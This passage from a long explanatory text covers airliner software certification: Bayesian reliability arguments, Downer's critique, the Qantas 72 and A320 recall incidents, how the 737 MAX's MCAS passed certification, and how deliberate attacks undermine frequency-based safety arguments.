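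The idea also helps engineers estimate how often redundant systems fail. They cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two programs, because an input that is hard for one may be hard for the other. Many aircraft systems, however, pair a complex program with a simple monitor that steps in when the complex program does something unsafe. Whether the monitor has a fault doesn't vary from one input to the next, so Rushby multiplies the complex program's failure probability by the probability that the monitor has a fault. If each is 1 in 10,000, the pair fails at most once in 100 million demands.

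A misunderstanding that affected both programs would undermine this result. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which the two probabilities are each 1 in 1,000 and that of a shared cause is 1 in 100,000. The total is 1.1 in 100,000, and the shared cause accounts for about nine-tenths of it.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

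Certifiers also want some protection in case the program is faulty. Flights without a failure provide it, because they make it less likely that the program has a fault that causes frequent failures. To calculate how much less likely, an assessor would normally have to assign a probability to each value of *q* beforehand, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify those probabilities.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by assuming the worst. The assessor commits only to a value of *p*, then finds the beliefs about *q* that give the most pessimistic prediction. Rushby and colleagues rely on a proof that, for a faulty program, these beliefs put all the probability on a single value of *q*. That value is intermediate, because a program with a high *q* would probably have failed already, and one with a very low *q* would probably survive the coming flights too.

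After *r* flights without failure, the chance of reaching *n* flights in total is:

[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ] ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ʳ]

Choosing the *q* that makes this smallest gives the following guarantees:

| Further flights, relative to those completed | If 90 percent likely to be fault-free | If 99 percent likely to be fault-free |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 9 times as many | 92.9% | 99.3% |
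| 999 times as many | 90.1% | 99.0% |

A failure-free record alone gives a program only an even chance of running for as long again without failure. An assessor who was 90 percent confident beforehand that the program had no faults can put that chance at 97.4 percent or more, so the prediction rests mostly on process evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, have since derived worst-case predictions of this kind for collections of possible prior beliefs.

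### Bootstrapping from early service

An airliner type may make between 100 million and a billion flights in its lifetime, while flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000. As the last row of the table suggests, such a short record adds almost nothing to a lifetime prediction. Rushby and colleagues answer that regulators initially need confidence only in perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft will be flying. If nothing goes wrong, those months of service support a prediction for the next six months and a larger fleet. The three researchers call this "bootstrapping".

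Suppose that each aircraft makes five flights a day and that each period lasts 180 days:

1. The 1,000 test flights support 9,000 flights by 10 aircraft.
2. The resulting 10,000 flights support another 90,000, by 100 aircraft.
3. The resulting 100,000 flights support another 900,000, by 1,000 aircraft.

If assessors start out 99 percent confident, the worst-case prediction for each period is about 99.3 percent. Real fleets grow more slowly than this calculation assumes, which makes each step safer.

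Bootstrapping limits how many flights a faulty program makes before a frequent fault appears. It does not remove the fault, so passengers in the first period are exposed to it. It also requires airlines to notice and report failures, and the regulator to be willing to ground the fleet when they do.

### Testing the premises

Rushby and colleagues did not measure the 0.99. They presented their account as the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in practice, but also as a hypothesis. They proposed two ways to find realistic values and acknowledged that both have weaknesses. One was to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of DO-178C objectives might ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address. The other was to count systems that had been in use for years without such failures.

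For the second method, an engineer who wanted 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of a process's programs are faulty would need about 300 consecutive programs without a fault, by the rule used earlier for test demands. Zhao and colleagues point out that even then nobody can be certain which earlier programs were perfect, only that they have run for a long time without failing. Rushby thought in 2009 that assessors could plausibly put the chance of imperfection at about 1 in 10,000 for a small monitor whose correctness had been formally proved. That estimate left out wrong requirements, which Rushby regarded as the main source of failure in safety-critical systems and treated as a flaw in the safety case as a whole. A figure for the aircraft has to include wrong requirements, but DO-178C provides little evidence about them.

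The theory also treats flights as independent and alike. Real flights share weather, dates, routes and maintenance, so a fault may cause no failures for years and then affect many aircraft in the same week. The textbook chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's approach warns that small differences in use can invalidate a service record, because software has many points where a slightly different input produces very different behaviour. A fault-free program will not fail on any mix of flights, so the minimum of *p* still holds, but the theory's predictions for a faulty program do not.

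A software change is more damaging, because the old version's flights count towards the new one only if engineers can argue that the change did no harm. Research on self-driving cars has begun to quantify such arguments. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for applying evidence about an old version to a new one, if assessors have grounds to believe the new version is an improvement.

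*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) covers the related case of a car that moves to a different setting. Assessors begin with 80 percent confidence in the car's reliability and 90 percent confidence that the new setting is no harsher than the old. After 200 scenarios without failure in the new setting, their confidence in the car's reliability is 84.4 percent. Another 1,000 from the old setting raise it only to about 89.9 percent, and the benefit levels off because doubts about the comparison remain. Airliner software changes rarely enough for a record to build up between versions, but this is harder with AI models that developers replace every few months.

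### Downer's rival explanation

John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, doubts that formal assessment explains why airliners are safe. *Rational Accidents* (2024) argues that even the most rigorous assessment can contain undetectable errors, because tests and models never reproduce the world exactly. The differences hardly matter for ordinary reliability, but to establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours, engineers would have to foresee extremely rare circumstances, and any small omission could invalidate the assessment.

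Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, illustrates this with the test in which engineers fire dead birds into a running engine. Experts have argued for years over which birds to use, how many and how fast. Yet aircraft have generally turned out to be as reliable as the assessments predicted. Downer's explanation is that the industry relies on three habits more than on its calculations:

- **Service experience.** Thousands of similar aircraft fly for decades and reveal problems that no test included.
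- **Learning from failures.** Investigators go to great lengths to find the cause of each accident, and engineers refine the design accordingly. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, designers learned that square window corners caused cracks that pressure tests had missed.
- **Design stability.** Manufacturers change so little from one type to the next that old lessons still apply. They adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after decades of military use.

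On this account, the regulator looks at how earlier systems performed, judges the changes harmless, and expects the new aircraft to do about as well. This resembles an insurer's calculation more than a prediction from tests. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, an essay on the panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, Downer calls rigorous analysis and oversight vital, but argues that they stop being useful well short of the reliability that airliners need. The rest depends on costly restraint by manufacturers, which regulators can't fully enforce because no rule can define exactly what counts as a light modification.

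Downer's main counterexample is Concorde, the aircraft for which regulators first worked out their numerical targets. Its wings, materials, speed and altitude were new to civil aviation. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in the year 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. One crash is weak evidence for that, because it is consistent with any true crash rate from about one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million.

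Critics can also question how stable the designs were. Downer cites research by Slayton and Spinardi, who found that many aviation engineers saw the move to composites as a radical innovation, but he takes this as a sign of how conservative those engineers are. That reply makes the thesis hard to refute, because almost any successful innovation can be called modest afterwards.

Software is a harder case for Downer. Military experience with electronic flight controls could show that the concept worked, but not that the new code Airbus's suppliers wrote for airliners was reliable. Zhao and colleagues report that this code has been used on a massive scale, apparently without a critical failure. They can't tell whether the programs were nearly faultless or whether diverse backup programs caught the failures, but either would be the result of deliberate engineering rather than long service.

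The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. Bootstrapping is a form of learning from service, and Zhao and colleagues want to estimate fault-freeness from earlier products of the same process, an approach that makes sense only if designs and methods stay fairly stable. The accounts differ most over a new kind of system built with great care. Rushby and colleagues would give it substantial credit before its first flight, while Downer would give it very little.

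### Rushby's own doubts

In the slides for a talk, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby wrote that DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, is hard to improve because "we do not know how well it works", or why. Rushby offered two interpretations of the record and did not know which was true.

All the jets in Boeing's statistics together have not flown quite enough hours to confirm, with 95 percent confidence, a software failure rate below one in a billion hours, and many of them had no critical software on board. On the optimistic reading, there has been enough flying without an accident caused by software to confirm that rate, and that might mean the standard alone holds the chance of a dangerous fault below one in a billion.

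On the other reading, several serious incidents suggest an actual failure rate of around one in 10 million hours. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft extensively, although they claim no credit for this under the standard. Perhaps that testing keeps the failure rate of faulty software below 1 in 1,000, while the standard keeps the chance of a fault below 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives one in 10 million. The standard would then still be useful, but it would account for much less of the software's reliability.

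### Qantas 72 and the A340 fuel emergency

The same talk cites one accident as probably due to software. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying as Qantas 72 pitched down abruptly off Western Australia, seriously injuring many people on board. One of its air data units had begun to send false readings. The flight control computers were programmed to filter out brief disturbances in the measured angle between the wing and the airflow, such as those from gusts, but they let some of the false values through, and the aircraft pitched down in response to a danger that did not exist.

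The hardware fault started the sequence, but Rushby traces the accident to the requirements. The program met its specification, which did not account for that pattern of bad data. Airbus gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty unit and later redesigned the logic.

Rushby attributes an Airbus A340's fuel emergency near Amsterdam in 2005 to requirements as well. The computer that moved fuel between the tanks stopped doing so, its backup did not take over, and the crew got no timely warning. One engine lost power and another began to falter, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The British investigators recommended that airliners have a low-fuel warning that works independently of the computers controlling the fuel. Such a warning would protect the aircraft from further faults that those computers' programs may have.

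Nobody died in either case, so neither appears in fatal accident statistics. Both still count against the theory's 0.99, because each program had a dangerous fault that its developers had not found. Neither case shows that DO-178B failed at its purpose of making the code match its requirements.

### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising near Tampa, Florida, when its nose dropped. The autopilot corrected the drop after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigator, BEA. The NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, were that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries.

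Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls. Particles from space can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. The suspected computer was version L104 of the elevator and aileron computer, which helps control pitch and roll. The elevators could, in the worst case, move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure, according to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, reported that the problem might affect about 6,000 jets.

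Radiation in the environment does not explain why one version was vulnerable and its predecessor was not. Regulators have long expected designers to protect against flipped bits, for example by storing critical values three times. One contributor to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a thread on a system safety mailing list, guessed that the developers had added a function to L104 without protecting the data it needed. It is not publicly known whether the mistake was in the code or in the requirements.

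Even the role of radiation is in dispute. EASA calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor", and the BEA notice mentions only a probable switchover from one computer to another. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that passengers suing Airbus, JetBlue and the computer's manufacturer point to that difference. The NTSB had not finished its investigation when The SCSC Newsletter (2026), published by Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, covered the case in May.

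The recall shows that little of a service record may still apply after an update. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) listed L104 as new in February 2024. A trade press report cited in the same mailing list describes it as an update meant to protect against loss of control. The A320 design had decades of service, but L104 had at most about two years, though it could still have flown on millions of flights in that time. The change probably looked small to those who approved it. This gives some support to Downer's case for restraint, but also to the objection that nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes are small.

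Airlines had to return each affected aircraft to the previous version, L103+, before its next flight, either by changing the software or by replacing the computer. The only exception was for up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. The FAA adopted the same measure in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). In July 2026, EASA began to allow other approved versions but kept the ban on L104.

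## How did the Boeing 737 MAX pass certification?

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two years later, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a flight control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving false readings. Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, but judged the danger moderate because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

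### What MCAS was for

The MAX is the fourth generation of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found early in the design that the MAX's new, larger engines tended to raise the nose when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, later examined the certification and reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that without a correction the aircraft might not have met the FAA's handling requirements.

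MCAS supplied the correction by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the large movable tail surface that carries the elevators. Pilots normally adjust the stabilizer, or "trim" it, so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. On the MAX as delivered, MCAS worked like this:

1. It became active when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed.
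2. It moved the stabilizer to lower the nose.
3. When the measured angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabilizer back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. In a real approach to a stall, the measured angle would fall as the nose dropped, but a faulty sensor's reading could stay high wherever the nose pointed, so MCAS could keep activating.

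### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's speed and altitude displays disagree with the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and MCAS soon lowered it again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, but retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew did not fully counter the last few activations, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

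The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, recounts that a third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening. On that pilot's advice, the crew used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor and landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stick shaker or the switches.

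On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. After MCAS had activated twice, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, and the switches also disable the pilots' electric trim. The crew could then move the stabilizer only with a hand wheel, which becomes harder to turn as speed and the trim error increase. The flight recorder shows that the pilots made two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the motor must have been connected again. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose once more. All 157 people on board died.

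### The case for calling it major

In its functional hazard assessment, Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, even if the system moved the stabilizer as far as it could. According to the NTSB, Boeing reasoned that pilots would notice the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier control column, and would immediately trim the aircraft back to normal. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes the cutout switches.

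Boeing used a simulator to test how its pilots would respond to unintended MCAS activation. Engineers moved the simulated stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate a sensor fault that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not experience the stick shaker or the speed and altitude warnings that the crews faced in both crashes. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots' responses.

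The assumption about timing came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that manufacturers seemed to use these four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in that time, and Boeing expected pilots to overcome this easily.

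The panel found no studies to support those times. It traced the three-second figure at least as far back as guidance from 1968, when crews constantly monitored their autopilots. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to deal with abnormal events, even ones they expected. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming and how to respond, unlike a pilot on an ordinary flight.

### How the class changed the target

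Classifying unintended activation as major loosened the numerical limit by a factor of 10,000, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Over the example fleet's 90 million hours, the looser limit would allow an expected 900 or so unintended activations instead of 0.09.

The ban on single failures also did not apply to this class. If Boeing had classed unintended activation as catastrophic, it could not have let one sensor trigger it, however reliable that sensor was. According to the House committee, Boeing's assessment did not rate the hazard as serious enough to require redundancy, such as a second sensor. A major condition also needs less analysis. A qualitative assessment is often enough, whereas a catastrophic condition usually requires fault trees and a search for common causes.

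Boeing did use a stricter class, hazardous, for an MCAS failure during more extreme manoeuvres. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing met that class's limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour by multiplying the probability of the failure by 10⁻³, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in that part of its flight range:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

With this credit, the system itself could fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the hazardous limit. The equipment could therefore fail ten times as often under the hazardous class as under the less strict major class. The panel considered this a misuse of the 10⁻³ figure, which the FAA had published to help engineers choose flight tests.

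### The ten-second response

Boeing had evidence against the four-second assumption as early as November 2012. In simulator tests of a runaway stabilizer during a tightening turn, one of its test pilots responded in about four seconds with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. An engineer then asked colleagues whether they should raise the failure's hazard class to catastrophic, on the assumption "that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

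Boeing kept the lower class. It recorded the slow response in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but it told the House committee that it could find no record of sharing those documents with the FAA. The committee acknowledged that Boeing was not required to share the result. The MAX's chief project engineer told the committee that he did not know about the slow response when he approved MCAS.

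One slow response during an unusual manoeuvre is weak evidence about airline pilots in normal flight. But at the fault rate the major class allows, Boeing's argument held only if crews failed to respond correctly no more than about once in 10,000 times. After one of two test pilots responded too slowly, that assumption needed to be tested in a much larger trial, with ordinary crews and realistic alerts.

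### The 2016 increase in authority

MCAS was originally meant for high speeds and unusual manoeuvres, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees.

This made the safety argument depend much more on pilots reacting quickly. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would reach 0.6 degrees in about two seconds and stop before the pilots were assumed to react. It would need more than nine seconds to reach 2.5 degrees, which matches the first activations in the two crashes. A crew that responded in four seconds would face less than half of that movement, while a crew that took ten would face all of it. Two activations with no correction between them could add up to 5 degrees. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that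 after two uncorrected activations the control column became too heavy to move.

After the change, Boeing's pilots evaluated the new version in a simulator, and Boeing decided to keep the same hazard classes. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any version of the MCAS software after the one that covered only high speeds. Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case, so it did not update the system safety assessment. It also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would trim the aircraft back to normal after each.

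A separate analysis of combined failures had a similar gap. For the angle-of-attack sensors, Boeing examined only what it considered the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. It already counted that case as catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS had made false readings from one sensor far more dangerous, and that single fault is much more likely than a combination of two failures, which can be rare enough to be acceptable.

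Boeing engineers asked the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015 one asked whether the company was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures with the MCAS implementation." After a test flight in June 2016, in which MCAS worked against the pilot's trim inputs, the same engineer asked what would happen if a reading was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. At a review meeting that month, Boeing's engineers and pilots concluded that they did not need to redesign MCAS.

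### What reached the FAA

Boeing had a commercial reason not to draw attention to MCAS. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, and it had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013 recorded a warning that if the company emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Boeing therefore described it as an addition to an existing trim system. In March 2016, within hours of the decision to strengthen MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the crew operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

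The Transportation Department's Inspector General, whose 2020 findings the House committee quotes, reported that Boeing's early briefings presented MCAS as a modification that would activate only under limited conditions, so the FAA did not emphasize it. The agency and Boeing wrote 88 "issue papers" recording how they settled difficult certification questions, and none was specifically about MCAS.

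The FAA originally kept the review of the stabilizer's safety assessment. Boeing submitted a version in November 2016, and in December the FAA accepted it and delegated final approval to Boeing's ODA unit, the employees who act on the agency's behalf. In January 2017 the FAA rejected another safety analysis related to MCAS because it needed corrections, but at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017.

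A careful reader of the submitted documents might still have missed the problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents, some of which had not been updated to cover low speeds. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment, while Boeing kept important assumptions in internal files. The information also arrived too late to influence the design.

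The rules for modified aircraft narrowed the review further because they focus on what has changed and the areas the change affects. The sensors fell outside that focus because they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them. The panel recommended that regulators also examine unchanged parts that affect what has changed.

### Delegation and independence

About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's ODA organisation. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for all of Boeing's airliner programmes. The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans, and later delegated more. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate, though it did not object to extensive delegation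 in itself. The panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39 percent of respondents perceived such pressure. At least four of these representatives knew of the ten-second result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The representative who had asked about single-sensor failures did not pass those concerns on to the FAA. Boeing's procedures told representatives to try to resolve problems inside the company first.

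An independent FAA review might not have rejected the design. The assumptions about pilots came from the agency's own guidance, and some of its leaders still defended them after the crashes. Committee staff asked Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, whether the reliance on one sensor and the lack of a risk assessment for the redesign had raised concerns after the Lion Air crash. Bahrami said they had not, because the design philosophy relied on pilots to intervene. Additional FAA engineers might have noticed the increased authority, but to reject the design they would also have had to question their own agency's guidance.

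### Boeing's and the FAA's replies

Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA that MCAS's range now included low speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the new version in flight tests. The committee agreed that some communications had mentioned the change. But in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about the wider speed range. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022.

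In a draft review after the Lion Air crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no violation of its rules. The House committee argued that if a compliant airplane could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review questioned whether Boeing had shown compliance in several areas, including stall behaviour, and asked the FAA to check them. In its letter to the FAA, it also warned that as systems grow more complex, compliance with every rule does not necessarily ensure safety.

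### The dispute over crews and maintenance

Indonesia's October 2019 final report lists nine contributing factors. Several concern Boeing's design and assumptions, including the reliance on one sensor. Others concern a Florida repair shop that had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, the incomplete maintenance log, and the crew's difficulty in handling the aircraft and working together. Investigators also rejected photographs that supposedly showed a successful test of the replacement sensor, because the photographs were of a different aircraft.

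Ethiopia's final report, from December 2022, attributes the crash to MCAS and the false readings to an electrical fault. American and French investigators, who had taken part in the inquiry, objected that it said too little about the crew's performance. The Americans thought a bird had probably damaged the sensor, and that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time. The captain had over 5,500 hours on 737s, but the first officer had only 207.

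Boeing's safety argument depended on nearly every qualified crew responding successfully. On the three flights that the NTSB examined, the crews responded in different ways, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The only crew that landed safely had help from a third pilot. Better maintenance would probably have prevented the first crash, and different crew actions might have prevented both, but neither point makes Boeing's argument sound.

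Pilots also lacked information that might have helped. Most did not learn MCAS existed until after the Lion Air crash. A warning that the two sensors disagreed was supposed to be standard, but a software mistake tied it to an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and kept delivering aircraft without telling airlines. The FAA did not consider the warning necessary for safety, and the warning would not have explained why the nose was dropping.

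### Which part of the safety argument failed

According to the investigations, the software did what Boeing had specified, apart from the missing warning, so the code does not explain the crashes. More rigorous work under DO-178C would have confirmed that MCAS met its requirements, which were to activate on one high reading and to start again after five seconds.

The requirements were dangerous because they gave one sensor control over a surface powerful enough to overcome the elevators and set no limit on how often MCAS could activate. They also conflicted with Boeing's broader design aims that MCAS should not interfere with the pilot's control or with recovery from a dive. Engineers could accept such requirements because the hazard class implied that the consequences would be moderate.

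That class rested on Boeing's untested assumption that almost every crew would quickly identify the fault amid several misleading alerts and correct it fully every time. This assumption was the main failure. A realistic simulator test could have exposed the mistake before anyone wrote the final code. Independent review also failed to catch it.

Fail-safe design could have prevented the crashes even with the wrong hazard classification. Boeing had already put a version of MCAS on a military tanker, the KC-46, with safeguards that did not depend on knowing how fast pilots react. That version used at least two sensors, activated only once at a time, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the column.

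### From the first crash to the redesign

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual revision with the symptoms of a false reading and an instruction to use the runaway stabilizer procedure. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a correction to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A failure condition at the limit of once per billion flight hours would take 15 billion hours to cause 15 crashes, more than seven times the hours flown since 1959 by all the jets in Boeing's statistics.

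The FAA nevertheless let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. At a meeting in late November, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the changes might take about six weeks. The second crash came 15 weeks after that meeting. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

The FAA approved the redesigned aircraft in November 2020:

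| Feature | KC-46 tanker | MAX as first certified | MAX since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One | Two, with MCAS disabled if they disagree |
| Repeated activation | No | Yes, while the reading stays high | No, once per high-angle event |
| Can pilots overcome it with the column alone? | Yes | Not after repeated activations | Yes |

The FAA also required a working warning for when the sensors disagree, revised crew procedures and simulator training. The redesign mostly removes the need to predict how quickly pilots will react. MCAS now stays off if one sensor gives a false reading, and if it activates wrongly for another reason, the crew can still hold the nose up.

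### The 2020 act and later reforms

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must review and validate the underlying assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings of compliance for critical design features. The act also gives the FAA a say in who joins an ODA unit, protects unit members' direct contact with the agency, and penalises companies that interfere with the members' work.

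These measures address failures the investigators documented, but their effect depends on how people apply them. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's reorganised ODA unit was better protected than before, but that its members could still face retaliation, for example through decisions about pay.

Congress relaxed another part of the act. The 737 is the only Boeing airliner family without a central alerting system that helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. The act required a modern alerting system on any airliner certified after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the MAX by then, and Congress exempted them. In return, it required additional safety features across the MAX fleet, including another source of angle-of-attack data.

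The Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to replace its "geriatric" guidance on system safety, because an advisory group had already proposed improvements in 2001. The FAA replaced it in August 2024 with its new rule and circular. The circular sets conditions for counting on pilots' responses in a safety assessment, which partly meets the NTSB's 2019 recommendations. In those recommendations, the NTSB also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots.

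The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing but supervises it more closely. It renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in 2025 and, by July 2026, had returned final approval of individual new aircraft to the company. The FAA kept more of the design review for itself, as it did for the MAX-7.

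## What happens to these arguments when someone chooses the inputs?

The FAA's method for assessing aircraft systems deals only with unintended hazards, such as the false sensor readings that led to the two 737 MAX crashes. Engineers following its circular allow for external events such as gusts, icing, lightning, bird strikes and the state of navigation services, but the FAA specifies that the term "does not cover sabotage or other similar intentional acts".

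The exclusion makes sense for a method based on frequencies. Engineers can estimate how often airliners hit birds, because the rate stays about the same however well the engines withstand the impact. An attacker looks for the weakest part of a system, tries again after failing and may tell others what worked. The frequency of attacks therefore depends partly on the design, and past counts may not predict future ones well.

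### A failure rate is an average over normal use

For a program that always responds to the same situation in the same way, the probability of failure is:

Σ P(*x*) × F(*x*)

P(*x*) is the chance of meeting situation *x* in normal use, and F(*x*) is 1 if the program fails in that situation and 0 otherwise. The sum of P(*x*)F(*x*) over all situations is the share of normal use in which the program fails. An attacker can replace the probabilities P(*x*), which make up the operating distribution. If F(*x*) is 1 for even one situation that an attacker can create, the program fails every time the attacker creates it.

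Suppose a program fails in one situation, which aircraft normally encounter once in a billion flight hours. The example fleet from the earlier sections has about a 9 percent chance of encountering it in 90 million hours. An attacker who can recreate the situation on ten flights causes ten failures. If the situation were ten times rarer in normal use, that chance would fall to about 1 percent, but the attacker would still cause ten failures.

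Rare failing inputs are harder to find by chance. If one input in a billion causes a failure, someone drawing inputs at random from normal use would need about a billion tries on average to find one. That would take less than 12 days on a copy of the software that handles a thousand inputs a second. A skilled attacker would probably need fewer tries, because they could study the design and use each response to choose the next attempt. They could also try inputs that never occur in normal use and so don't affect the average failure rate there, however badly the program handles them.

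### What this does to the earlier arguments

Failure-free testing shows only that failures are rare among the kinds of situations the testers sampled. Suppose a program reads four sensor values, each with 65,536 possible levels, which makes about 18 billion billion combinations. If all were equally likely and the program failed on one in a billion, it would meet the target, but an attacker could still make it fail by supplying any one of about 18 billion combinations.

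Redundancy has a similar weakness. Suppose an aircraft has two satellite navigation receivers, and each gives a wrong position once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But a transmitter that imitates the satellites can give both receivers the same wrong position, so comparing them will not reveal the problem.

Engineers searching for common causes may miss a deliberate false signal, because they look among faults, mistakes and external events, and the definition of an external event excludes such signals. Separately written programs may not help either. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, eight of the 27 programs failed together on two of a million test cases. An attacker would choose those cases, even though they barely affect the average failure rate.

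Service history also depends on conditions staying the same. As of October 2020, there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on airliners' computer systems, according to *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. That record might mean that the systems resisted attacks, or that few capable people had tried. A record without failures could end in a day if someone published a working attack, even if the aircraft had not changed.

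The argument from fault-freeness holds up better, because a program without faults has none for an attacker to trigger. But the program must then be free of faults on hostile inputs as well as ordinary ones, and assessors may have much less reason to believe that. Likewise, a mathematical proof protects only against the inputs it covers.

### How aviation assesses attacks

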